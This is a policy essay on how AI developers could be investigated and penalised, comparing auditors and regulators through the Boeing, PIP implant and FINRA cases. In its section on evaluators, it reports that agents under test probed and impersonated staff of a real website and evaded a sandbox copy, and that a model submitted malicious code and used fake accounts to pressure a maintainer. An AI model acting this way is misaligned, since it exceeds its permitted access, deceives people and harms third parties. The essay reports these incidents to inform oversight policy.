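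Private auditors need additional rules, because they may also work for one of the developer's competitors or hope to. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without authority, but that law does not cover most contractors. The contract or a new statute would have to impose similar penalties. Either could also require auditors to read the most sensitive material in a secure room, and bar them from working for a competitor on the same subject for a year or two. Reading the material on the developer's computers would make leaks less likely, but the developer might then be able to see what the auditors searched for, so the auditors should have their own equipment.

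Security clearance protects the government's secrets, not the company's, and many investigations would not need it. The three people at OpenAI read transcripts of a serious cyberattack without any apparent need for classified information. Investigators would need clearance if a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model or an AI agent had broken into a military network. Officials may also want to keep a software flaw secret until its owner has fixed it, but a promise of confidentiality is usually enough.

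Since clearance can take months, a government that plans to hire auditors should clear a small panel before it needs them. An auditor who applied for clearance on the day of an incident might arrive after the developer had retrained the model, moved the engineers to other projects and, if no law required it to keep the logs, deleted them.

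## Enforcement power: what happens after a bad finding

After investigators read the logs and find a serious failure, someone still has to make the developer fix it. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. A regulator can usually take increasingly severe measures, from publishing its findings to stopping the activity. An auditor can take very few of these measures without help.

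| Measure | What a dedicated regulator can do | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Publish it, within the secrecy rules in its statute | Publish it, if the contract or the law allows |
| Order to correct | Give a binding order with a deadline | Recommend a repair |
| Fine | Impose it, or ask a court to | Report the breach to officials |
| Limit on activity | Cap output, users or a model's permissions | Make its certificate conditional on the limit |
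| Suspension | Halt the activity until the company fixes the fault | Suspend its certificate |
| Withdrawal of permission | Revoke a licence, if the law requires one | Withhold or withdraw its certificate |
| Prosecution | Usually pass the evidence to prosecutors | Pass the evidence to officials |

The power of a certificate depends on what its holder would lose without it. Private classification societies certify that ships are sound, and a ship that loses its certificate will usually lose its insurance too, so a society can in practice keep a ship in port. In Connecticut, a developer that loses its verification loses only evidence it could have used in a lawsuit. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a model is released, so a bad result from a private tester could keep the model off the market, but the government would still make the decision.

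### What the FAA did to Boeing

The FAA used several of these measures within weeks of 5 January 2024, when the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737. The next day it grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. On 24 January it approved the inspection that each aircraft had to pass before flying again, and barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month, a limit that Shepardson and Catchpole, reporting for Reuters, call "unprecedented". Inspectors then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its fuselage supplier and found repeated breaches of quality-control rules. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing them.

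In September 2025, 20 months after the accident, the FAA said it was seeking a $3.1 million fine from Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. A new 737 MAX sells for roughly $50 million after discounts, so the proposed fine was only about 6% of the price of one aircraft.

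The production cap probably mattered more to Boeing than the proposed fine, because a manufacturer gets most of its money when it delivers an aircraft. But the cap cost Boeing less than it might seem, because investigations and a strike kept production well below 38 a month in 2024 anyway, and Boeing reached that limit only in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised the cap to 42 that October, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). If Boeing could have built four more aircraft a month for the roughly five months in between, the cap delayed about 20 aircraft worth around $1 billion, which is more than 300 times the fine.

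In May 2026 the FAA let Boeing raise MAX production again, to 47 a month, after another review of the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next MAX production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. Boeing therefore had to keep satisfying inspectors for more than two years if it wanted to raise production. A fine has no such effect once it is paid. The FAA also restored permissions gradually. In September 2025 it let Boeing's delegates resume certifying some new MAX aircraft as fit to fly, a job it had taken away after the two fatal crashes.

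Prosecution was up to the Justice Department. It had charged Boeing in 2021 with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in those crashes, and had agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. After the panel blew out, the department decided Boeing had not met them. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, after a new settlement worth about $1.1 billion.

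The FAA had most of these powers before the accident. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that the FAA's weak enforcement had contributed to the accident, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers recorded the removal of parts.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Regulators often promise more inspections after a failure like this. The Gujarat pollution regulator that took part in the experiment on auditors also tested whether more inspections work. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on an experiment with 960 plants, about half of which were randomly chosen to be inspected at roughly twice the usual rate. The regulator could not direct the extra visits to plants where it expected trouble.

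The extra visits led to more citations for breaking the rules, but severe penalties hardly became more common and average emissions barely fell. One likely reason is that a plant moderately over the limit had little to fear from a citation. Indian law did not let the regulator impose fines itself. It could send warnings, demand a deposit, or close a plant and cut off its water and electricity, but it saved closure mainly for the worst polluters.

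But Duflo and colleagues suggest that the main problem was poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, they estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

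The two explanations are compatible, since finding an extreme polluter helps most if the regulator is willing to punish it. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors by assigning auditors at random. That can be a good idea even if randomly selecting which plants to inspect is not.

An AI regulator could easily visit every frontier developer, but it couldn't examine billions of training and evaluation runs, so it would need to target its checks inside each company. It would also need penalties for ordinary failures. An auditor whose only sanction is to withhold a certificate would need them too, because it may let a moderate fault pass if withholding the certificate would shut down a developer's main product.

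### Orders and fines in the EU

The EU has some of the strongest penalties now in force for frontier models. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Outside experts can carry out that evaluation, so their findings can lead to a measure that they cannot impose themselves.

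The act calls these measures requests, but the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks the act's rules for general-purpose models, misleads the Commission or refuses it access to a model. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

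A fine takes time, because the European Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, shows a breach of the act. This power would work well against a developer that had skipped a required safety assessment, but it would be harder to use against one that had apparently done everything the act requires and still built a dangerous model.

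The EU also amended the act in July 2026 to strengthen the AI Office's powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy and seal records, and order it to preserve documents. They can charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of enforcement. If a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

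Daily penalties suit a stalling company because they grow until it cooperates. But the new powers cover AI systems, not the underlying models, so they may not help with an agent that escapes during training. The powers also do not allow officials to enter an office in San Francisco.

On its help page about the EU AI Act, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" and formal powers as something to use if those discussions fail. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to make it comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

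The Commission has sounded less patient since the AI break-ins of 2026. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

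### Fines in California and New York

American states can impose only much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the RAISE Act's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws penalise large developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make certain false statements or break their own safety frameworks.

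The maximum penalties in both states were originally ten times higher. California's legislators cut theirs from $10 million while debating the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York amended its act to cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines would compare as follows.

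| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |

Suppose that keeping a promise in its safety framework would delay this developer's next model by a week and cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $7.7 million. If breaking the promise carries a 25% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $250,000, so the developer would save money by breaking it. At the same 25% chance, the fine would have to be more than $31 million for keeping the promise to be less expensive.

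The EU's maximum fine is far higher, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. The EU calculates the 3% limit from the previous year's turnover, so the limit is less severe for a company that is growing fast. In the American states, several violations could add up to a larger sum, but the penalty sections don't explain how to count violations that last for weeks or involve hundreds of agents.

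A developer may lose more than the fine, because a public finding may also drive away customers or help a victim win a lawsuit. But the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that many AI companies are now so large that penalties from existing agencies are "little more than a budget line". It points to another option. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, can ban a person who has falsified records from working in the industry. An AI executive who hid an incident might fear such a ban more than a fine that the company would pay.

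### Stopping a model

The FDA's greatest power is that nobody may market a new drug without its approval, which the AI Now Institute calls a "big stick". The EU, California and New York have no equivalent for frontier models. Developers can release a model unless somebody stops them, and the penalty sections of the two state laws provide only for fines.

Regulators may also hesitate to stop a model that is already in wide use. If hospitals and banks have built their software around it, withdrawing it overnight could do serious harm. The FAA limited this harm by grounding only the aircraft that had the suspect panel. An AI regulator could similarly cut off a model's access to the internet, block certain kinds of request or make the developer return to the previous version. A developer can keep an old model available quite cheaply, unlike an airline, which seldom has older aircraft in reserve.

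A model that the developer uses only internally is harder to stop. OpenAI voluntarily switched off the main model in the Hugging Face hack, which was internal. The EU's rules may not cover such models, so the Commission might have had no power to order its withdrawal. To cover such cases, a law would have to apply to training or running a model as well as selling one.

The cap on Boeing's production suggests how a regulator could use that power. The regulator could limit how many agents a developer runs internally, or which systems they can reach, and loosen the limit each time the developer's monitoring passed an inspection. The developer would then have a commercial reason to improve its monitoring quickly.

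The EU's rules also apply to models that a business supplies free of charge, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission would need to use its urgent powers before the release.

Foreign developers can be harder to penalize. The EU's rules apply wherever a developer is based, according to guidance from the European Commission, but collecting a fine is easiest if the company has money or customers in Europe. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away and has no European office may have very little to lose. The FDA deals with foreign drugs partly through import alerts, under which border officials automatically detain certain products, but AI models don't pass through customs. A government could order app stores and cloud companies to stop offering a model,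 which would inconvenience most users but wouldn't stop determined ones.

### Candour and punishment

The people who understand a model best may say less to a body that could stop the model or fine their employer. The Boeing door plug investigation shows how hard it can be to get people to talk even to investigators who cannot punish them. Two months after the accident, the NTSB still didn't know who had worked on the panel. Boeing had no record of the work and had recorded over the security video. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told senators that the focus on individual workers' names might discourage Boeing's staff from talking to investigators.

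A company's managers also have financial reasons to stay silent. Suppose a Californian developer breaks its own framework and causes an incident that the law requires it to report. If it reports the incident, the state may fine it $1 million for breaking the framework. If it hides the incident, it risks two fines totalling $2 million, but with a 25% chance of discovery the average cost is $500,000, so it saves money by staying silent.

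Making both fines ten times larger doesn't remove the developer's incentive to hide an incident. Reporting then costs $10 million, while hiding costs $5 million on average. The state could instead waive the fine for a breach that the developer promptly reports. Or, if the chance of discovery is 25%, it could make the penalty for hiding an incident more than three times the penalty for the original breach. California, New York and the EU all set the same maximum for both, though officials could take concealment into account when they choose the amount.

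The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, along with developers' assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This protects a company from bad publicity and competitors, but the attorney general can still sue it.

Supporters of an aviation-style system reply that one body should investigate and another should punish. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. After the door-plug accident, the FAA opened its own investigation into whether Boeing had broken the rules. An AI engineer might be more willing to explain a mistake to an investigator who had no say in any fine.

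Separating investigators from the regulator reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The FAA takes part in the NTSB's investigations and can read its published reports, so Boeing's staff know that what they say may reach the regulator. An AI law could bar the regulator from using people's statements to investigators as evidence for a fine. It should not extend this protection to logs and internal messages, because a developer could then keep damaging evidence from being used by the regulator by handing it to the investigators first.

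Separation also requires two teams to do some of the same work when experts on frontier models are scarce. A regulator can't always wait for the final report, either. If investigators discover that agents can still get into other companies' systems, they should tell the regulator immediately, even if that makes some engineers more cautious.

In the EU, the Commission both investigates developers and fines them. Hiring a private investigator would not necessarily separate those two jobs. In Britain, a contractor who investigates a bank, known as a "skilled person", cannot fine the bank but sends the findings straight to the FCA, which can. The bank's staff therefore have almost as much reason to be guarded with the contractor as with the regulator.

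## Accountability: who checks the investigator

An investigator may mistakenly clear a dangerous model or cost a developer months of sales over a fault that doesn't exist. Who can catch and correct such a mistake depends on whether the investigator is a public regulator or a private auditor.

### Checks on a regulator

Suppose a regulator clears a model that later breaks into a hospital's computers. The responsible minister or president can demand an explanation and perhaps replace the regulator's head. Legislators can question officials in public, change the agency's budget or rewrite the law, as Congress did after the official inquiries into the 737 MAX. Public auditors, such as GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain, can examine the regulator's files and report to the legislature.

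Journalists and members of the public can make freedom-of-information requests, though these often reveal more about how a regulator works than about the companies it oversees. Britain's FCA, for example, answered a request about the cost of its skilled person reviews, but its staff would normally commit an offence if they released confidential information firms give them.

The courts are a stronger check, mainly for developers. A developer can ask a judge to overturn an order, and American courts will set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. People who think the agency was too lenient have a much harder time, because the Supreme Court ruled in Heckler v. Chaney (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A regulator therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit for being strict than for being lax. A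 legislature could partly correct this by making the regulator publish its reasons whenever it clears a model despite a serious finding, and by letting certain outsiders challenge those reasons in court.

### Checks on a contractor

A state-contracted auditor answers first to the officials who hired it. If they notice that a report is poor, they can reject it, withhold payment, end the contract or sue. Legislators will usually question the officials rather than the auditor. The officials can then say they relied on the auditor, while the auditor says it answered the questions in the contract. To avoid this, the contract could name one official who must accept or reject the report and explain the decision.

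Professional rules are a second check. An accountant who knowingly approves false accounts can lose the right to practise. People who evaluate AI models do not belong to a comparable profession, although California will be able to remove auditors from its new register.

A government may hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence because the penalty is so severe. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licences to audit American listed companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed, leaving four very large accounting firms in the world instead of five. Even fewer firms can examine a frontier model. A government could more easily fine the firm or ban the individuals responsible.

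A contractor may also be able to keep its working papers private. These are the notes, test results and drafts that show how an auditor reached its conclusions. The US Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency holds, but usually not papers that a contractor wrote and kept. British law also covers information that a company holds on a public authority's behalf, so access there depends largely on the contract. Without the papers, a second expert cannot tell whether the auditor ran a test badly or skipped it. Auditors will object that their papers contain methods they sell and secrets that belong to the developer. The state could meet most of that objection by keeping a full copy and showing it only to reviewers.

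### The certifier that missed the silicone

The remaining check is a lawsuit by someone the auditor failed to protect. A long European dispute over breast implants shows how well such a lawsuit can work.

Before selling implants in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company. Notified bodies closely resemble licensed auditors, because governments approve them but each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breaches, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. From 2001 to 2010, PIP sold nearly a million implants filled with defective gel. More than 18,000 French women have had theirs removed.

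PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this during TÜV's annual audits. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP became insolvent, so many women tried to get compensation from TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German appeal court rejected her claim. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, the judges thought that certification did not exist to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

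In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed with the first point and partly agreed with the second. It held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. They have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but if evidence suggests that a device might break the rules, they must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left national law to determine when a notified body that fails in this duty must compensate the people harmed.

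Schmitt then lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the lower court had found no warning signs that should have alerted TÜV, though French courts eventually found such signs.

| Date | French court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable and must pay each woman €3,000 |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Overturns the Toulon ruling |
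| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, the highest civil court | Annuls the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | In another case, TÜV is liable to more than 13,000 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms TÜV's liability and rejects September 2006 as the start of its duty to make surprise visits |

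The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found that checking PIP's accounts would have exposed an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the number of implants PIP made and the amount of gel it bought from its only authorised supplier. That should have led to surprise visits, which would have exposed the hidden silicone. According to the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), PIP bought no authorised gel at all in 2004, and TÜV's auditors had access to the accounts that showed it.

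The French position now seems settled. Le Quotidien du Médecin says the 2023 rulings definitively confirmed TÜV's liability but were only a step towards compensating the tens of thousands of victims worldwide. The Cour de cassation ruled on the certifier's liability again in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, explain that a certifier can be liable if it should have made surprise visits, or visits prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites both rulings.

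The courts did hold the certifier liable, but the women waited 13 years after the fraud came to light for them to confirm it. The sums were also small, at €3,000 each, or about €39 million for the 13,000 women in the 2021 Aix case. TÜV Rheinland can probably afford that, but a nonprofit such as METR would struggle to. A government that relies on lawsuits to keep AI auditors careful would therefore have to require the auditors to carry insurance.

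The case also shows the danger of a narrow mandate. TÜV's auditors concentrated on PIP's quality system, but the clue was in its purchases. At a frontier developer, the clue might be a computing bill far too large for the models it has declared. An auditor contracted to check only the safety framework might see that bill and decide it was outside its remit. The EU later required certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A contract for an AI auditor could require similar visits, and require the auditor to follow up anything suspicious, even if it is outside the original questions.

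### Suing a regulator

Victims usually find it much harder to sue a public regulator for the same kind of failure. In 1973 a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 approaching Paris killed most of the people on board. Relatives and the airline, Varig, sued the US government, arguing that its aviation authority had negligently approved an aircraft that did not meet the fire-safety rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected the claims because Congress had barred lawsuits over policy choices such as the authority's decision to rely on manufacturers and spot-check their work.

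The protection is weaker if an official ignores a specific duty. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had given their child the disease, because they alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving the test data its own rules required. An AI law that required a regulator to check particular evidence before clearing a model would therefore leave the regulator more open to lawsuits than one that left the decision to its judgment.

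Britain's FCA is not liable for negligence. People can claim damages from it only if it acted in bad faith or breached their human rights, and bad faith is very hard to prove. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its liquidators sued the Bank of England, which had supervised BCCI, for deliberate misconduct. They abandoned the case in 2005, after 12 years.

There are good reasons to protect regulators from lawsuits. Almost every serious accident involves some company that a regulator could have watched more closely, and taxpayers would pay the damages. A regulator that feared such claims might refuse to approve anything new. Oddly, though, if a public official and a private auditor overlook the same warning, the victim may be able to sue only the auditor. On this one point, hiring private auditors could make the state's investigations more accountable to the public.

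A private auditor's liability to people harmed by an AI system it investigated depends on the country and the type of harm. In 1995 Britain's highest court ruled that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost on a ship its surveyor had allowed to sail. Three years later, the Court of Appeal ruled that a private inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. A company whose data an AI agent stole might therefore have a weaker claim against an auditor than a patient injured when an agent shut down a hospital's computers. In the United States, a contractor that does exactly what the government lawfully told it to do may share some of the government's protection from lawsuits.

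### When evaluators cause the incident

Investigators can cause harm directly, as well as by missing problems. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a private evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events that month in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents obtained no private data.

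Trajectory published its own account on the same day. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the firm tried to keep the agents off the real site by giving them a copy, but they worked this out and twice returned to the real one. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in its supervision while a manager was on medical leave.

As Neely points out, nobody required either organisation to publish. The reporting laws in California and the EU apply to developers, and Trajectory was testing the agents for others or for research, much as an auditor would. Neely thinks that knowing the other side would publish did more to encourage openness than any statute. That is plausible here, because Epoch AI studies these systems and noticed the activity. A small business might never find out that an evaluator's agents had tried to get into its website, in which case the evaluator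 would not have this reason to disclose it.

Other testers have had similar accidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company for a test and unknowingly gave it a name that matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real site. Public testers have had accidents too. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious part of the British institute's incident in July, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute found no real-world harm.

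AISI, the British institute, also chose to disclose its incident, in its *Incident Report*. But AISI is part of a government department, so if it had kept quiet and a newspaper had found out, a minister would have had to answer to Parliament. If the same had happened at Trajectory, the company would have had to answer mainly to its customers.

Epoch AI has proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: getting informed consent before a test, monitoring the test as it runs and reporting fully afterwards. A government that hires auditors could put all three in its contracts without waiting for a new law. It could also add a deadline for telling anyone affected and require a trained substitute for every supervisor. It would be harder to impose these rules on evaluators that developers hire. The simplest solution is probably to extend the legal duty to report incidents to anyone who runs a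 frontier model in a test, including public institutes.

### How much power a private body may have

In the United States, the Constitution also limits what private investigators may do. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it accepted a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a public commission decided. American courts still broadly distinguish between letting private parties make binding decisions and letting them make proposals for a public body to decide on.

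The best-known model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees it. Several AI developers and legislators want something similar for AI. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) explains why such a body might not be as quick and flexible as they hope.

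When Congress created the present system in 1934, it left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the private bodies' rules and to enforce the law directly. Frazier expects an AI version to develop the same way. The private body would exercise public power without enough accountability if it had little supervision, but close supervision would create the delays that its supporters wanted to avoid.

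Recent cases make close supervision more likely. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would in effect put the firm out of business, but the court did not stop FINRA from holding its own hearing. The law is less clear on a private authority that Congress created in 2020 to oversee horse racing. One appeals court ruled that its enforcement powers were unconstitutional, while others upheld the scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of its ruling on the Federal Communications Commission's private contractor.

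For AI, the risk of losing in court increases with the auditor's power. An auditor that tests a model and reports to officials faces little risk from these cases because it doesn't decide anything. A private body that could block a model's release would be in much the same position as FINRA when it tried to expel Alpine. The MONITOR Act falls between the two, and would probably satisfy a court because the Commerce Department would make the decision. But officials who could not question a test might sign whatever the private testers sent them, which would add little accountability.

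Frazier would divide the work among several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One body might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. Public agencies would still decide whether to demand evidence, impose penalties or stop a release, and would have fixed deadlines for deciding. Existing agencies know their own subjects well but, like the FAA, may lack AI experts. Frazier also accepts that developers might look for the most lenient body, and would reduce that risk with a minimum federal standard.

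Other jurisdictions have different limits. The British Parliament can give almost any power to a private body. Since 1958, the EU's court has restricted how far EU institutions can hand over decisions that involve wide discretion. This is another reason for the Commission's outside experts to advise on a model and leave the decision to the Commission.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Even if officials make the final decision, a private auditor may already have made the most important choice by deciding what counts as safe. The British MPs want an elected government to make that choice. The people who might be harmed can vote out that government but not an auditor. Some will never use the model or benefit from it, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a different product.

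Supporters of private auditing can answer that the state would still make this choice. The legislature would set the standard, and the auditor would only measure the model against it, as a garage in Britain checks a car's brakes against government limits. This answer is convincing when the standard is as clear as the one for brakes.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given the state few ways to check private certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the attorney general would have approved certifiers whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the bill did not define. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan and apparently had to approve at least one applicant. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the only penalty for a bad certifier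 would have been losing its approval. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought that only a handful of organisations were qualified, including itself.

A California bill would have let a private certifier decide how much risk Californians should bear, and the state could only have accepted or rejected the certifier's whole plan. Businesses and consumer groups both objected to the bill's vague wording. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria, and a coalition that included children's advocates wanted much clearer directions before legislators delegated such decisions to private bodies. The legislature later removed much of the scheme, but Connecticut's pilot still lets applicants propose their own definition of acceptable risk.

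A precise standard helps a lot without removing the problem. Suppose the law said that a model may escape from a test environment in no more than one run in 1,000. An auditor runs the test 3,000 times and sees no escapes. If the model's true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of being fooled in this way could pass the model. An auditor who accepts only a 1% chance would need about 4,600 runs. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the British cyber test, the extra runs would cost about $270,000. Unless the law sets the level of confidence, the auditor chooses it, and a cheaper test gives the public less protection.

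The auditor would also have to decide what counts as an escape and how hard to push the model. Trajectory's instruction never to give up probably made its agents more likely to misbehave. Two honest auditors could test the same model against the same legal limit, one with that instruction and one without it, and reach opposite conclusions.

Public regulators make choices like these too. The FAA, for example, set its one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures in its own guidance, without Congress choosing the number. The argument for elected government is that politicians should be able to find out which numbers the experts chose and change them, even though they would do badly at setting every number themselves. Congress can question the FAA about its guidance and order the agency to rewrite it. Under the early version of SB 813, California's attorney general could not have changed any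 part of a certifier's plan.

If a standard is too vague for an auditor to apply without deciding how much risk is acceptable, the auditor should report what it measured and how uncertain the result is, and leave the verdict to an official. It should also list every threshold and test condition it had to choose itself. Legislators could then see which decisions they had delegated without meaning to, and write the most important ones into law.

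## Dividing the work between public and private bodies

If officials set the limits and auditors only measure, a government still has to decide which measurements to make itself. Australia's plan to have an institute test models and a regulator punish developers doesn't answer this question, because both bodies are public. Stein and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to answer it by looking at how other industries divide the work.

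### What nine industries do

One study compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU that covers large online platforms. It split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. It scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors and recorded which steps the public body takes part in.

| What the auditors check | Average score | Steps that involve the public body |
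|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Developing the method |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | Developing the method |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing the method |
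| Radio devices | 1.4 | Developing the method |

Four of the factors make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality: how sensitive the information is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, how uncertain the risks are, and how badly third parties could be hurt. The other three are the number of competing companies, the rarity of the auditors' skills and the amount of public attention.

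Their advice follows from three questions. The first is whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. If it is not, the second question is who can do it most efficiently, and a large number of audits favours private firms. The third is which of the available auditors has the qualities that the first two answers require.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for severe risks when the tests need deep access to a model, such as a view of its internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. The researchers would also let state-appointed private experts do the deep tests. They mainly want to stop developers from choosing the auditor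 for critical work.

The table shows what governments do, which may not be what works. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness. Aviation ranks second, yet the FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' own staff. Some of the scores are also doubtful. Stein and colleagues rate the potential harm from bad accounts as low because Britain's national risk register lists no accounting disaster, although Enron's collapse cost investors tens of billions of dollars.

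AI's score ranges from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. A score of 1.7 would place AI below power grids, where private auditors do most of the work, and a score of 2.9 would place it above nuclear plants. So the method helps people who already agree about the risks to divide the work, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the risks are small.

### How many staff?

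Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits if the risks are critical. They divided each regulator's auditing staff by its industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The FAA had about 1,800 auditing staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars, which comes to roughly 720 for AI. The same calculation based on medical devices gives 100 to 200.

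A second set of estimates came from 11 people who worked at AI developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits. They suggested that within one to three years, each of four demanding kinds of test might occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model. If six developers each released three major models a year, those tests would need between 60 and 600 full-time staff. The two methods give roughly similar results, though both ranges are very wide.

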